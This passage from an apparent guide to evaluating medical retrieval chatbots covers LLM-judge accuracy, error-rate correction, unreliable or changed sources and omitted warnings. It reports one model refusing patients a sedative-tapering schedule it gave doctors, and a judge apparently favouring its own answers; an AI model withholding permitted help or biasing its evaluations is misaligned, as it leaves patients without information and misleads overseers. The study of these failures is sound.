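|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (validation) | 50 | 428 | 78 | 96 | 50 |
| Prostate and breast cancer (test) | 60 | 404 | 47 | 100 | 38 |
| Real tumour-board cases | 40 | 519 | 46 | 99 | 25 |
| Neurology | 65 | 474 | 52 | 100 | 0 |

The 78% is from the set on which the team tuned the system. For example, they added four worked examples to the prompts because this raised sensitivity on that set from 44% to 78%. On the other three sets, the system caught about half the false facts. A hospital should use these lower figures in planning. Even these may be too high, because the evaluators reviewed the system's verdicts instead of labelling the claims independently, and people tend to accept a verdict they have already seen.

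The abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 80%, but no rate in the last column is above 50%. The only 80% in the paper's results tables is for MedGemma 27B, an open medical model, on the validation set. The detection rates are also based on very few cases. About eight of the 404 claims in the test set (2%) are hallucinations, so a detection rate of 38% means that about three were detected.

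Correction improved the answer in 50% of the tumour-board cases and made it worse in 7.5%. But when the system wrongly flagged a correct fact in these cases, the rewritten version was false 17% of the time. For patient-facing text, it seems safer to send flagged claims to a clinician than to have the model rewrite them without review.

### Estimating the true error rate

Suppose a hospital's chatbot makes 1,000 claims, 30 of them unsupported, and a judge checks them with the tumour-board sensitivity of 46% and specificity of 99%:

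| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Supported | 10 | 960 | 970 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 14 of the 30 unsupported claims, passes the other 16, and wrongly flags about 10 supported claims. Its reported error rate of about 2.4% is close to the true 3% only because these false alarms offset many of the missed errors.

The observed rate can be corrected. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

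true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the unrounded observed rate of 2.35%, this gives:

(0.0235 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.46 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0135 ÷ 0.45 = 3%

The top line removes the false alarms, and the division scales up the remainder to allow for missed errors.

The correction needs very accurate inputs. If the judge's specificity were 98% instead of 99%, the same observed rate would imply that only 0.8% of claims are unsupported. If the specificity were 100%, the observed rate would imply 5.1%. Published specificities rounded to a whole percentage are therefore too coarse for this correction.

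Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If clinicians measured this judge's error rates on 100 unsupported and 400 supported claims, the 95% interval for the true rate of unsupported claims would run from 0% to about 6%. If they instead labelled 500 randomly chosen chatbot claims without using the judge, and found 3% unsupported, the interval would be about 2% to 5%. When errors are rare and the judge misses half of them, reading claims directly gives a more precise estimate for the same effort. A corrected judge is more useful when it is more accurate or errors are more common.

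The formula still works when the clinicians' sample contains a much higher share of unsupported claims than everyday answers do, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about reusing one set of error rates for several models. With the Munich figures, using the validation set's 78% sensitivity and 96% specificity to correct the hospital's 2.35% would have given an estimated error rate of −2.2%, which is impossible. A judge needs a new test whenever the chatbot, the type of question or the judge itself changes.

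### Scores near 100%

*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAG system built on 300 guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). GPT-4.1-Mini judged the faithfulness of answers to 70 questions, using Ragas with prompts adapted to medicine. OpenAI's o4-mini with retrieval scored 0.995, and the other models with retrieval scored between 0.983 and 0.993. Models without it scored between 0.348 and 0.596, except for Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, which scored 0.883.

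The score clearly separates systems with retrieval from models answering from memory, but it is much less useful for comparing systems with retrieval to each other. Only three of o4-mini's answers lost marks, and the largest deduction was the judge's mistake. That answer, about thyroid tests, scored 0.857, which is what six supported claims out of seven would give. The guideline lists two groups, adults with a suspected pituitary problem and all children and young people, then adds an instruction below the list that applies to both. Because of the layout, the judge applied the instruction only to children and rejected a correct claim about adults.

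An average of 0.995 over 70 answers means a total loss of 0.35 points, and this single error accounts for 0.143 of them, or about 40%. The gap between 0.995 and 0.993 is therefore too small to rank two models.

Seven clinicians read the answers from o4-mini and GPT-4.1 to the same 70 questions. On average, each marked 3.0 of o4-mini's answers and 1.0 of GPT-4.1's as unsafe, although o4-mini had the slightly higher faithfulness score. Most of the unsafe answers left out important details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening, and a faithfulness score can't detect omissions.

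Adding a second judge to check completeness would not easily solve this. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with three kinds of scoring instructions on patient-facing answers. The probability that a judge ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read the vast majority of all the answers.

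### Disagreements between judges and clinicians

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* used GPT-4o with retrieval, one of the two systems under test, as the judge, so the system scored its own answers. It gave them an average of 1.71 out of 5 for sources and references, but nurses gave them 3.98.

The judge scored all 17 pairs of answers and the nurses scored only eight, but this can't explain the gap. An average of 1.71 over 17 answers is a total of 29 points. Even if the nine answers the nurses didn't read had each received the minimum score of 1, the other eight would average only 2.5.

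The paper suggests that the judge gave less weight to sources than the nurses did, or had difficulty applying this part of the questionnaire. We can't tell from the scores which was closer to the truth, because neither the judge nor the nurses had to check whether the references supported the text. Their total scores for the retrieval version were similar, at 25.24 out of 30 from the judge and 24.23 from the nurses, because the judge's higher scores on other items offset its lower score for sources. The judge also rated the retrieval version 0.76 points higher for accuracy than ordinary GPT-4o, while the nurses found a difference of only 0.16. This may be partly because the judge preferred its own answers.

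Other judges are too literal. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a judge flagged 35.2% of the content of clinical notes as hallucinated, while clinicians flagged 10.4%. The judge rejected "postprandial pain" for "pain after I eat", and the generic name lisinopril where the transcript had the brand name Zestril. A chatbot for patients makes the same substitutions in reverse. After the team added rules for synonyms, paraphrase and clinical inference, the judge flagged 9.1%. This is close to the clinicians' rate, but the judge and the clinicians may have flagged different statements. A rule that permits clinical inference can also let through claims that need knowledge from outside the source.

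The best prompt for one model may be wrong for another. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open models on 710 sections of German letters that explain tumour-board results to patients. Two oncologists had marked the major and critical errors, and the judges found between 13% and 90% of them, depending on the model and prompt. Adding detailed written rules to the prompt helped four models but lowered MedGemma 27B's detection rate by about 10 percentage points, to the low of 13%. In the Munich study, MedGemma had the highest sensitivity of the seven models compared (83%). The two tasks differed, but a hospital that had chosen MedGemma because of the Munich result could have missed most of the serious errors in letters like these.

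The judge that found 90% of the errors also raised many false alarms. Repeating the same test with a different random seed changed between 6.5% and 10.3% of verdicts, depending on the judge, so it is worth running a judge several times on the same answers before relying on it.

Judges can also misdescribe an answer or report flaws it doesn't have, as happened in studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026). Requiring the judge to copy the relevant words from the passage, as Zhang and colleagues did in their citation study, makes such mistakes easier to spot.

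### Dividing the work

Even a mediocre judge can save clinicians time if they use its verdicts to choose what to read first. Pakull and colleagues consider the best judges good enough to flag text for expert review but not to replace experts, and Collaco and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement.

In the example with 1,000 claims, the judge screens everything and clinicians check all 24 flagged claims, of which they confirm 14 as unsupported. They also check a random sample of 200 from the 976 that the judge passed. Suppose they find three unsupported claims there:

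estimated missed errors = 976 × 3 ÷ 200 = about 15

estimated error rate = (14 + 15) ÷ 1,000 = 2.9%

The 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.6%. This estimate doesn't depend on anyone else's figures for the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it also gives a new figure for sensitivity, 14 ÷ 29, or 48%. The clinicians have read 224 claims and found 17 errors for the developer to fix. They would have found about seven in 224 claims chosen at random.

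Clinicians should review a sample of whole answers so that they see each claim in context, although the clustering of claims within answers will widen the confidence interval. They should receive the flagged and passed answers mixed together, without the judge's verdicts, so that they don't look harder at the flagged ones. They should also record any warnings missing from each answer, since the judge is likely to overlook them.

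When staff are busy, the random sample is the check they are most likely to drop, since most of the answers in it will be correct. Without it, nobody would know about the 16 errors that the judge missed. A clinician should also read every answer where a wrong dose could seriously harm a patient, whether or not the judge has flagged it.

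## Faithful answers from wrong, outdated or promotional sources

Even a perfect faithfulness check does not catch problems in the source itself. If a misprinted ward leaflet gives the fever threshold as 39°C instead of 38°C, the check will score a chatbot as faithful for repeating the error and mark it down for giving the correct figure from its training.

How much faithfulness protects patients depends on whether the sources are more reliable than the model's own knowledge. Suppose a share *f* of a chatbot's statements follow the sources and the rest come from training. If *s* is the share of source statements that are wrong and *m* is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, then roughly:

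share of wrong statements = f × s + (1 − f) × m

With good leaflets (s = 2%) and a less reliable model (m = 10%), raising faithfulness from 80% to 100% cuts the share of wrong statements from 3.6% to 2%. But when the only relevant passage is wrong (s = 100%), the same increase in faithfulness raises that share from 82% to 100%.

### A trusted page changes

A source that was sound when a developer chose it can later become unsound. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The earlier version, quoted by Pharmacy Times, stated that studies had shown no link between the two. According to Axios, the new version calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not ruled out a link with infant vaccines.

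The change was not based on any new finding. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services devised it without input from the relevant CDC staff. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. later said he had ordered it himself. The agency had previously changed the page only after consulting its own specialists. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, that contradict the supposed link between vaccines and autism.

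The department defended the new text by saying that studies have not definitively ruled out an association. But no study can prove that one thing never causes another, so the same could be said of almost any safe product. The page also uses evidence selectively. It mentions a large Danish study that found no link between aluminium in childhood vaccines and any of 50 disorders, then casts doubt on the result using details from a supplementary table (KEYT, 2025).

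Here is how a reviewer would judge three claims against each version of the page:

| Claim in the answer | Earlier page | Changed page |
|---|---|---|
| Studies show that vaccines do not cause autism | Full support | Contradiction |
| Studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism | Contradiction | Full support |
| Vaccines cause autism | Contradiction | No support |

The check still prevents the chatbot from exaggerating, since even the changed page doesn't support the last claim. But it now rejects the accurate statement and passes the misleading one. If the chatbot followed the new text as closely as the old, a developer who watched only the faithfulness score would see no change.

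Many people would have chosen this source. The autism researcher Alycia Halladay told KRDO that families had heard for years that the CDC website was the place to go. Consumer Reports advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on government websites, major medical institutions and reputable journals. It also advises opening the links and talking to their doctor. In this case, opening the link would only have confirmed that the chatbot had reported the page accurately.

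A hospital should approve or reject individual pages rather than whole publishers. Dropping the CDC altogether would be an overreaction, since one researcher who responded to The Transmitter considered most of the agency's other information on autism accurate and helpful.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that depends heavily on such pages. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, answers from about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer.

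In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), the physician and epidemiologist Céline Gounder notes that America.gov promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. The CDC's page still had the changed wording on autism in July 2026, when Pezzulo quoted it in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (2026).

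Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. For each wrong answer, the developer needs to know whether the chatbot misreported a page or accurately repeated a page that was wrong.

In some of the chatbot's answers, the government's documents were more reliable than the claims they were used to check. In August, President Trump claimed that the United States required 72 injections for children. The chatbot replied that the CDC provides guidance for clinicians and does not require 72 shots (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). It added that CDC materials described protecting children from 14 diseases before the age of two, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It also corrected a claim that Americans pay the lowest drug prices in the world.

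On vaccines and autism, restricting a system to official sources could have the opposite effect. In October 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics informally tested ChatGPT, which has no such restriction. Ross (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave the CDC's recommendation of two doses of measles vaccine and answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism (*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). A reviewer who compared that answer with the changed CDC page would mark the statement about autism as contradicted, although it is correct and important.

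One informal test can't show how often ChatGPT would answer this way, but developers shouldn't count on a model to reject bad sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a January study in the *Lancet* in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims as true and the least reliable accepted more than half. Companies have since updated many of those models, which may do better now, but a model told to use only the retrieved passages is even less able to dispute them.

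### Sources with something to sell

Publishers that profit from a treatment have a reason to overstate its benefits. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada measured how often chatbots send patients to such publishers. They asked six chatbots common questions about stem-cell treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's. They repeated the questions for London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto.

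The 540 queries produced 5,025 links. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026), 23.4% of the links led to businesses selling treatments to consumers, compared with 3.7% to government and other public institutions. On average, each answer had about nine links, about two of them to these businesses. Many of the businesses made unsupported claims about treating the three conditions, according to the release.

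The share of links that went to commercial providers varied widely among the six chatbots: 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The researchers asked all six the same questions, so the differences probably reflect how each product searches and which results it keeps, both of which developers can change.

The figures show where the links went, but not how often the chatbots repeated the clinics' claims or whether those claims matched the linked pages. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a separate audit of chatbot answers, in which researchers tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025 on five topics, including stem cells. The headline result combines all five topics and comes from models that are now old, so it doesn't show how often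 chatbots repeat the clinics' claims about stem cells.

A faithfulness check offers little protection against promotional claims. In an invented example, a clinic's website claims that "stem cell infusions improve speech in children with autism", and a chatbot repeats the sentence with a link to the website. The answer passes the check because the link works, the quotation matches and the passage supports every part of the claim. If the chatbot had written "a clinic that sells the treatment claims that it improves speech", the answer would be just as faithful and much more useful to a parent. Reviewers could require this kind of attribution whenever a source has a commercial interest, although leaving the source out is usually better.

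Search tools can make the problem worse because they rank pages by how well they match the question. The Mayo Clinic team's search score combines similarity of meaning and overlap of words, neither of which measures reliability. A clinic can write a page to match the questions parents ask. In the Simon Fraser study, 17.3% of the commercial links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells. The researchers had not asked about this therapy, and they believe the clinics created pages about stem cells purely to appear in searches.

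A reader may not notice any of this from the answer. Jiang and colleagues also scored the five chatbots' pancreatitis answers on four visible signs of accountability: who wrote the information, where it came from, what interests lay behind it and how current it was. All five chatbots' answers showed few of these signs, including those from Grok 4.3, which had the highest average score.

A hospital that assembles its own collection can easily exclude material from stem-cell clinics, but the collection may still include leaflets from companies that make drugs, dressings or glucose monitors. These leaflets can be accurate and well written, but a clinician should check whether they leave out cheaper alternatives.

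### Old pages, other countries and other patients

A page can also be accurate for its intended readers but wrong for the person asking. In the Pennsylvania test, ChatGPT gave the US schedule for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, with a first dose at 12–15 months and a second at 4–6 years. The UK's National Health Service used to give the second dose at three years and four months but moved it to 18 months in January 2026.

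Now imagine that a parent in London asks a chatbot when her 18-month-old should have his second dose. Three documents could each produce a faithful answer:

| Retrieved document | Answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current US page | At 4–6 years | Wrong country |
| UK leaflet from 2025 | At three years and four months | Out of date |
| Current UK leaflet | At 18 months | Nothing |

The first two answers would lead her to postpone a dose that is already due. A reviewer who sees only the passage and the answer would pass both answers.

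Whether a source is suitable also depends on the patient. The MMR vaccine contains weakened live viruses, so doctors do not give it during pregnancy or to people with severely weakened immune systems. A general page that recommends it to unvaccinated adults is as unsuitable for a pregnant woman as the back pain leaflet that listed ibuprofen.

Splitting documents into passages makes these mistakes harder to spot. A leaflet usually gives its country, intended readers and date of issue on the first or last page, while the vaccination ages may be on page three. After the split, the passage about ages may lack those details, so neither the model nor the reviewer has the information to identify it as old or foreign. Developers can fix this by attaching the title, country, intended readers and date to every passage.

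US vaccine schedules also need watching. In August 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was working to implement a new presidential order on childhood vaccines. While policy is changing, a document only a few months old may already be out of date, and a newer one may be less reliable than the one it replaced. A document's date is therefore a reason to recheck it, but doesn't show which version is correct.

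### Sources that disagree

Large collections will contain conflicting documents, and even a single page can contradict itself. The changed CDC page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", now with an asterisk. According to a note further down, the heading remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. If software split the heading and the new text into separate passages, two chatbots using the page could give opposite answers, each faithful to the passage it received.

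Official sources also disagreed with each other. CBS News found that other US health agency pages about autism and vaccines had not changed by early afternoon on the day it reported the new wording. According to Halladay, the UK, Canada, Mexico and European countries maintained that vaccines do not cause autism. A chatbot that searched official pages from several countries would probably retrieve both positions.

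The usual verdicts work badly when retrieved passages conflict. If a claim counts as contradicted whenever the source contradicts any part of it, a chatbot that takes either side gets the worst verdict. If reviewers look only for a supporting passage, both sides pass. A panel should add a separate label, such as "passages conflict", and record which documents are involved so someone can resolve the conflict.

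How the chatbot should respond depends on how its sources conflict. If two current guidelines recommend different ages for starting a screening test, the chatbot should explain that experts disagree and which guideline applies where the patient lives. If one document has replaced another, the chatbot should use the new one and doesn't need to mention the old. If one source is plainly wrong, presenting the two side by side would be misleading. A parent told that health agencies disagree about vaccines and autism would probably think that scientists disagree as well. Clinicians have to make these decisions in advance, because the model can't reliably identify the kind of conflict from two passages.

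### Reviewing the knowledge base

The cheapest safeguard is a short record for every document. For the MMR leaflet it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Lead immunization nurse, by name |
| Publisher and funding | National Health Service; no commercial funding |
| Country and intended readers | UK; parents of young children |
| Last clinical review | 12 January 2026 |
| Next review due | 12 July 2026, or as soon as the schedule changes |
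| Replaces | 2025 leaflet, removed from the search index on 12 January 2026 |

The owner needs to be a named person with the authority to remove the document. A department's shared mailbox is a poor substitute, since everyone can assume someone else is reading it. The last row matters because uploading a new leaflet doesn't delete the old one, and a search tool may well return both. Software can also stop retrieving a document whose review date has passed, but it should alert the owner first. Otherwise the only passage with an urgent warning could drop out of the search results without the owner knowing.

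#### Reading the sources

Clinicians should also read the knowledge base itself and check it against current medical knowledge. This can be more efficient than reading answers, because one wrong passage may affect hundreds of them. A small team could review the 360 pages behind the Mayo Clinic's postoperative chatbot, but reviewing 29,000 government websites this way is not feasible.

For a large collection, the team can use the search log to count how often the search returned each passage in the past month. They can then read the most frequently returned passages first, along with any about doses, pregnancy or warning signs. Two clinicians should read the riskiest passages.

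#### Testing conflicting passages

The team can test how a chatbot handles conflicting sources by giving it the 2025 and 2026 MMR leaflets together and asking when the second dose is due, in ten different wordings. The team then swaps the order of the leaflets and asks again, because a model may favour whichever passage comes first, and repeats the test with the dates removed.

If the chatbot gives 18 months every time the dates are visible, it is probably using them. If it is just as accurate without the dates, it may be answering from training, and the test is then a poor guide to how it would handle a change too recent for its training data. Testing it on an invented schedule for a fictional vaccine would avoid this problem. A chatbot that combines the leaflets' advice, for example by giving a range from 18 months to three years and four months, needs clearer instructions or a cleaner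 collection.

#### When a document changes

Many chatbots draw on websites that can change without notice. The safest arrangement is for the chatbot to answer from a saved copy that a clinician has approved. Each night, software compares the copy with the live page and sends any changed sentences to the document's owner. The chatbot switches to the new text only after the owner approves it.

With this procedure, the owner of the CDC page would have seen the new text about autism before any patient did, and could have replaced the page with one from the American Academy of Pediatrics. Keeping the saved copy would not have been enough, because a patient who followed the citation would have reached a live page that contradicted the answer.

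The delay is a problem when a regulator discovers a dangerous drug interaction, because patients need the new text the same day. A hospital can use a separate route for safety alerts, or have the software suspend the affected passages until someone has read the change. Telling patients to call the pharmacy in the meantime is better than repeating withdrawn advice.

After approving a change to a document, the team should ask the chatbot every saved question for which the search previously returned that document, plus a few new questions in case the new text now appears in answers on other topics. A clinician then compares the old and new answers. The developer must also clear any stored answers. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) notes that America.gov may store some answers for up to two hours. Lotz and her colleagues also got different replies to the same political questions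 on the same day, and experts suggested several explanations, including stored answers, chance and the use of two models. The team should therefore ask each question more than once and record the time.

### Is choosing sources a separate duty?

A developer might argue that wrong, outdated or promotional sources are not a faithfulness problem. The hospital chooses the documents, and the chatbot reports them accurately. A faithfulness score measures only the accuracy of that reporting, so a bad leaflet is not a fault in the score.

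This is right as a point about measurement. If reviewers marked down every answer that followed a bad leaflet, the developer could not tell whether to fix the model or the collection of sources. Reviewers would also have to judge what is true, and clinicians agree less about that than about what a passage supports. Reviewers who could overrule any source might sometimes be wrong or out of date themselves.

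The reply is much weaker as a way to divide responsibility. A translator's readers know that someone else wrote the book, but patients receive a single answer in the hospital's name. They can't be expected to know that one team checked the wording and another was supposed to check the leaflet. The developer has also made the sources more important by instructing the model to use nothing else, because the model's other knowledge might have corrected their errors. The developer can therefore reasonably insist that a clinician approve the documents before launch.

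The two duties should therefore be scored separately and assigned to different people, but the hospital should not release a chatbot until both are done. Faithfulness reviewers can help check the sources with little extra work. They should judge support without considering whether the source is correct, as Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to do. But a clinician who reads a passage closely enough to judge support will often notice that it is wrong, and needs somewhere to record the concern. One extra column, "concern about the source", is enough if each entry goes to the document's owner, who can withdraw the document that day. These entries don't change the faithfulness rate.

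## What is left out and what the patient understands

A chatbot can accurately repeat a sound, current leaflet and still put a patient at risk if it omits a warning or the patient misunderstands the answer. Suppose a woman goes home with her broken wrist in a plaster cast and asks how to look after it. The chatbot tells her to keep the cast dry, rest her hand on pillows and move her fingers. All three instructions are in the leaflet, so the answer scores 100% for faithfulness, even though it omits the leaflet's warning to go to hospital at once if the fingers turn blue, cold or numb. These signs may mean the cast is cutting off the blood supply.

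### Why saying less can raise the score

*MedRAGChecker* (2026) is a tool for checking biomedical RAG answers. Its faithfulness score, like most, counts only the claims an answer makes. If an answer makes ten claims and two lack support, it scores 80%. Deleting those two reasonably raises the score to 100%, but the score stays at 100% if six of the other eight are also deleted, leaving the patient with only two pieces of advice.

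Vague wording can raise the score in the same way. "Go to hospital at once if your fingers turn blue, cold or numb" contains several details that a passage might not support. Almost any leaflet supports "Contact a doctor if you are worried about your cast", but it leaves patients to work out alone which symptoms should worry them. A developer who adjusts the prompt to maximize the faithfulness score may well get answers like this.

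When Ren tested models for the midwives' assistant, omissions and refusals did not count as unfaithful, because such an answer "invents nothing". *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to write accurate long answers, describes a combined score that falls when a model makes few statements, which discourages one-line answers. In medicine, though, it also matters which statements the answer includes. If a score only counts statements, five supported tips about showering with a cast can make up for a missing warning about numb fingers.

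### Listing what an answer must contain

The list of must-have statements that a clinician writes for tracing errors can also serve to score completeness. It should cover when to seek help and how urgently, and who should not follow the advice, even where the leaflet omits these points. For the invented cast question, it might look like this:

| Must-have statement | Harm if omitted | In the answer? |
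|---|---|---|
| Go to hospital at once if your fingers turn blue, cold or numb | Severe | No |
| Go to hospital at once if the pain keeps getting worse despite painkillers | Severe | No |
| Keep the cast dry | Moderate | Yes |
| Rest your hand above the level of your heart for the first few days | Moderate | Yes |
| Move your fingers regularly | Mild | Yes |

The answer contains three of the five statements, so its completeness is 60%. This is too generous, because both of the missing statements are emergencies. *First, do NOHARM*, the study that had specialists rate thousands of possible actions, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. With those weights:

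weighted completeness = (8 + 8 + 1) ÷ (24 + 24 + 8 + 8 + 1) = 17 ÷ 65 = 26%

The researchers chose these weights partly because they produced stable model rankings, so the weights don't measure how much worse one harm is than another. A panel could choose different weights, but it should do so before scoring.

Even a weighted average lets many minor tips make up for a missing emergency warning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends a safety cap to prevent this. With that cap, the cast answer would fail however many other tips it contained. The review describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. A simple average would have hidden this difference. The study used five deliberately difficult scenarios,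 so these rates are probably worse than usual.

Writing the lists takes time, and models can help. In the NOHARM study, eight models suggested 17,278 actions, and physicians helped merge similar ones and checked the results before specialists rated them. But an action that no model suggests may never reach the list. A clinician can reduce this risk by drafting a list alone first, then using the models' suggestions to find gaps.

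The panel also needs a rule for partial matches. NOHARM gave half credit when an answer included the right action but got a detail such as the dose or duration wrong. Its automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The paper describes this as very strict for advice to doctors, but it seems right for patients, who may not make the inference.

### How often answers leave things out

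Omissions seem to be more common than invented statements, although the best figures come from other tasks. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues used various prompts to have GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then looked for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

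| | Invented content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as invented sentences per note. The omission percentage in the first row is only about twice the invention percentage because the two have different denominators. An invented sentence was more likely than an omission to be a major error, as the paper emphasizes, but there were so many omissions that major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one.

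The balance between inventions and omissions also depends on the prompt. With one of the best prompts, 25 notes contained one major invention and ten major omissions. With another, they contained two major inventions and no major omissions.

These figures are a limited guide to patient chatbots because summarizing a consultation differs from RAG. A consultation note has one source and should preserve whatever matters in it. A RAG model may receive twenty passages and should leave out most of their content, so reviewers can't simply count the missing sentences. The essential warning may also be absent from the passages, as essential statements often were in the large study of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. A doctor who was at the consultation may notice a gap in the note, but a patient has nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with.

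The 1.47% hallucination rate is also unusually low. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

Studies of medical advice are closer to what a patient chatbot does, and they also find more omissions. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a study of stroke, a system of several cooperating models had an omission rate of 24.5% and a hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 38.5% and 33.6% for a single model.

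NOHARM tested 20 language models and four clinical RAG tools on questions that doctors send to specialists. Each system made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. The four RAG tools had the lowest error rates, but many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which make up much of a patient leaflet. Asking for more complete answers improved the general models but made the RAG tools worse, so developers should test such an instruction before relying on it.

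#### Patients may be told less than doctors

In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) gave models 22 clinical problems twice, once in a patient's words and once as a question from a doctor. Gringras, a physician, listed six to eight critical actions for each problem. All five models that could be compared omitted more when answering the patient. Models included actions likely to trigger their caution about 13 percentage points less often for patients, but there was no significant difference for the other actions.

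One patient had ten days' supply of the sedative alprazolam left and a six-week wait for a psychiatrist. Claude Opus refused in all five answers to the patient to give a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one every time a psychiatrist asked. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether the refusals were wrong. Every refusal also warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, and according to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short to come off the drug safely.

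The benchmark uses problems chosen to provoke this kind of withholding, so the 13-point gap doesn't apply to ordinary questions. The paired questions also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail. The gap is still a good reason to test a patient chatbot with patients' own questions rather than a clinician's version of them.

#### Asking a model what is missing

Model judges are poor at finding omissions unless they have a list to check against. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and tested eight judge designs on them. When the error was added or altered content, the judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

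Different wording and repeated votes didn't solve the problem. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. But the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A clinicians' must-have list would let the judge skip the first step and check for specific statements, such as the warning about numb fingers.

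### Supported sentences that mislead

An answer can also pass every claim check, contain everything on the list, and still mislead. All the examples in this table are invented, and a leaflet supports every quoted sentence:

| Problem | Answer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order | To someone with diabetes and low blood sugar: "Eat some toast. Have a sugary drink. Check your blood sugar." | The leaflet puts the sugary drink first and the toast last, because toast works too slowly |
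| Emphasis | To a man with chest pain: six sentences on stretches for a strained muscle, then "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm." | He may start stretching before he reaches the warning |
| False implication | To someone with high blood pressure: "You can take paracetamol for a cold. This cold remedy contains paracetamol." | The remedy also contains a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure |
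| Personal fit | To someone with kidney disease: "A low-sodium salt substitute can help lower your blood pressure." | Many substitutes contain potassium, which can build up dangerously when the kidneys work poorly |
| Mistaken premise | To someone who asks how to keep leftover antibiotics for next time: "Store the capsules in a cool, dry place." | Patients should not save antibiotics for a later illness |

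#### Order and implication

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether automatic checks detect events presented in a misleading order in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took summaries of books and television episodes, shuffled the events, and had GPT-4o-mini write each new sequence as a smooth story. FactScore, which checks each atomic fact separately, scored 50.45 at telling the true summaries from the shuffled ones, where guessing would score 50. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.23 when it evaluated the whole text at once.

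The texts weren't medical and the model is old. But checking claims separately discards their order, so a newer model using the same method would have the same problem. For instructions, a reviewer can list the steps in the order they appear in the answer and compare the list with the leaflet.

To find false implications, the reviewer can write down what the patient would probably conclude from the whole answer, then check that conclusion as if the answer had stated it. In the cold remedy example, the conclusion is "This remedy is suitable for people with high blood pressure", and the leaflet doesn't support it.

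#### Personal fit

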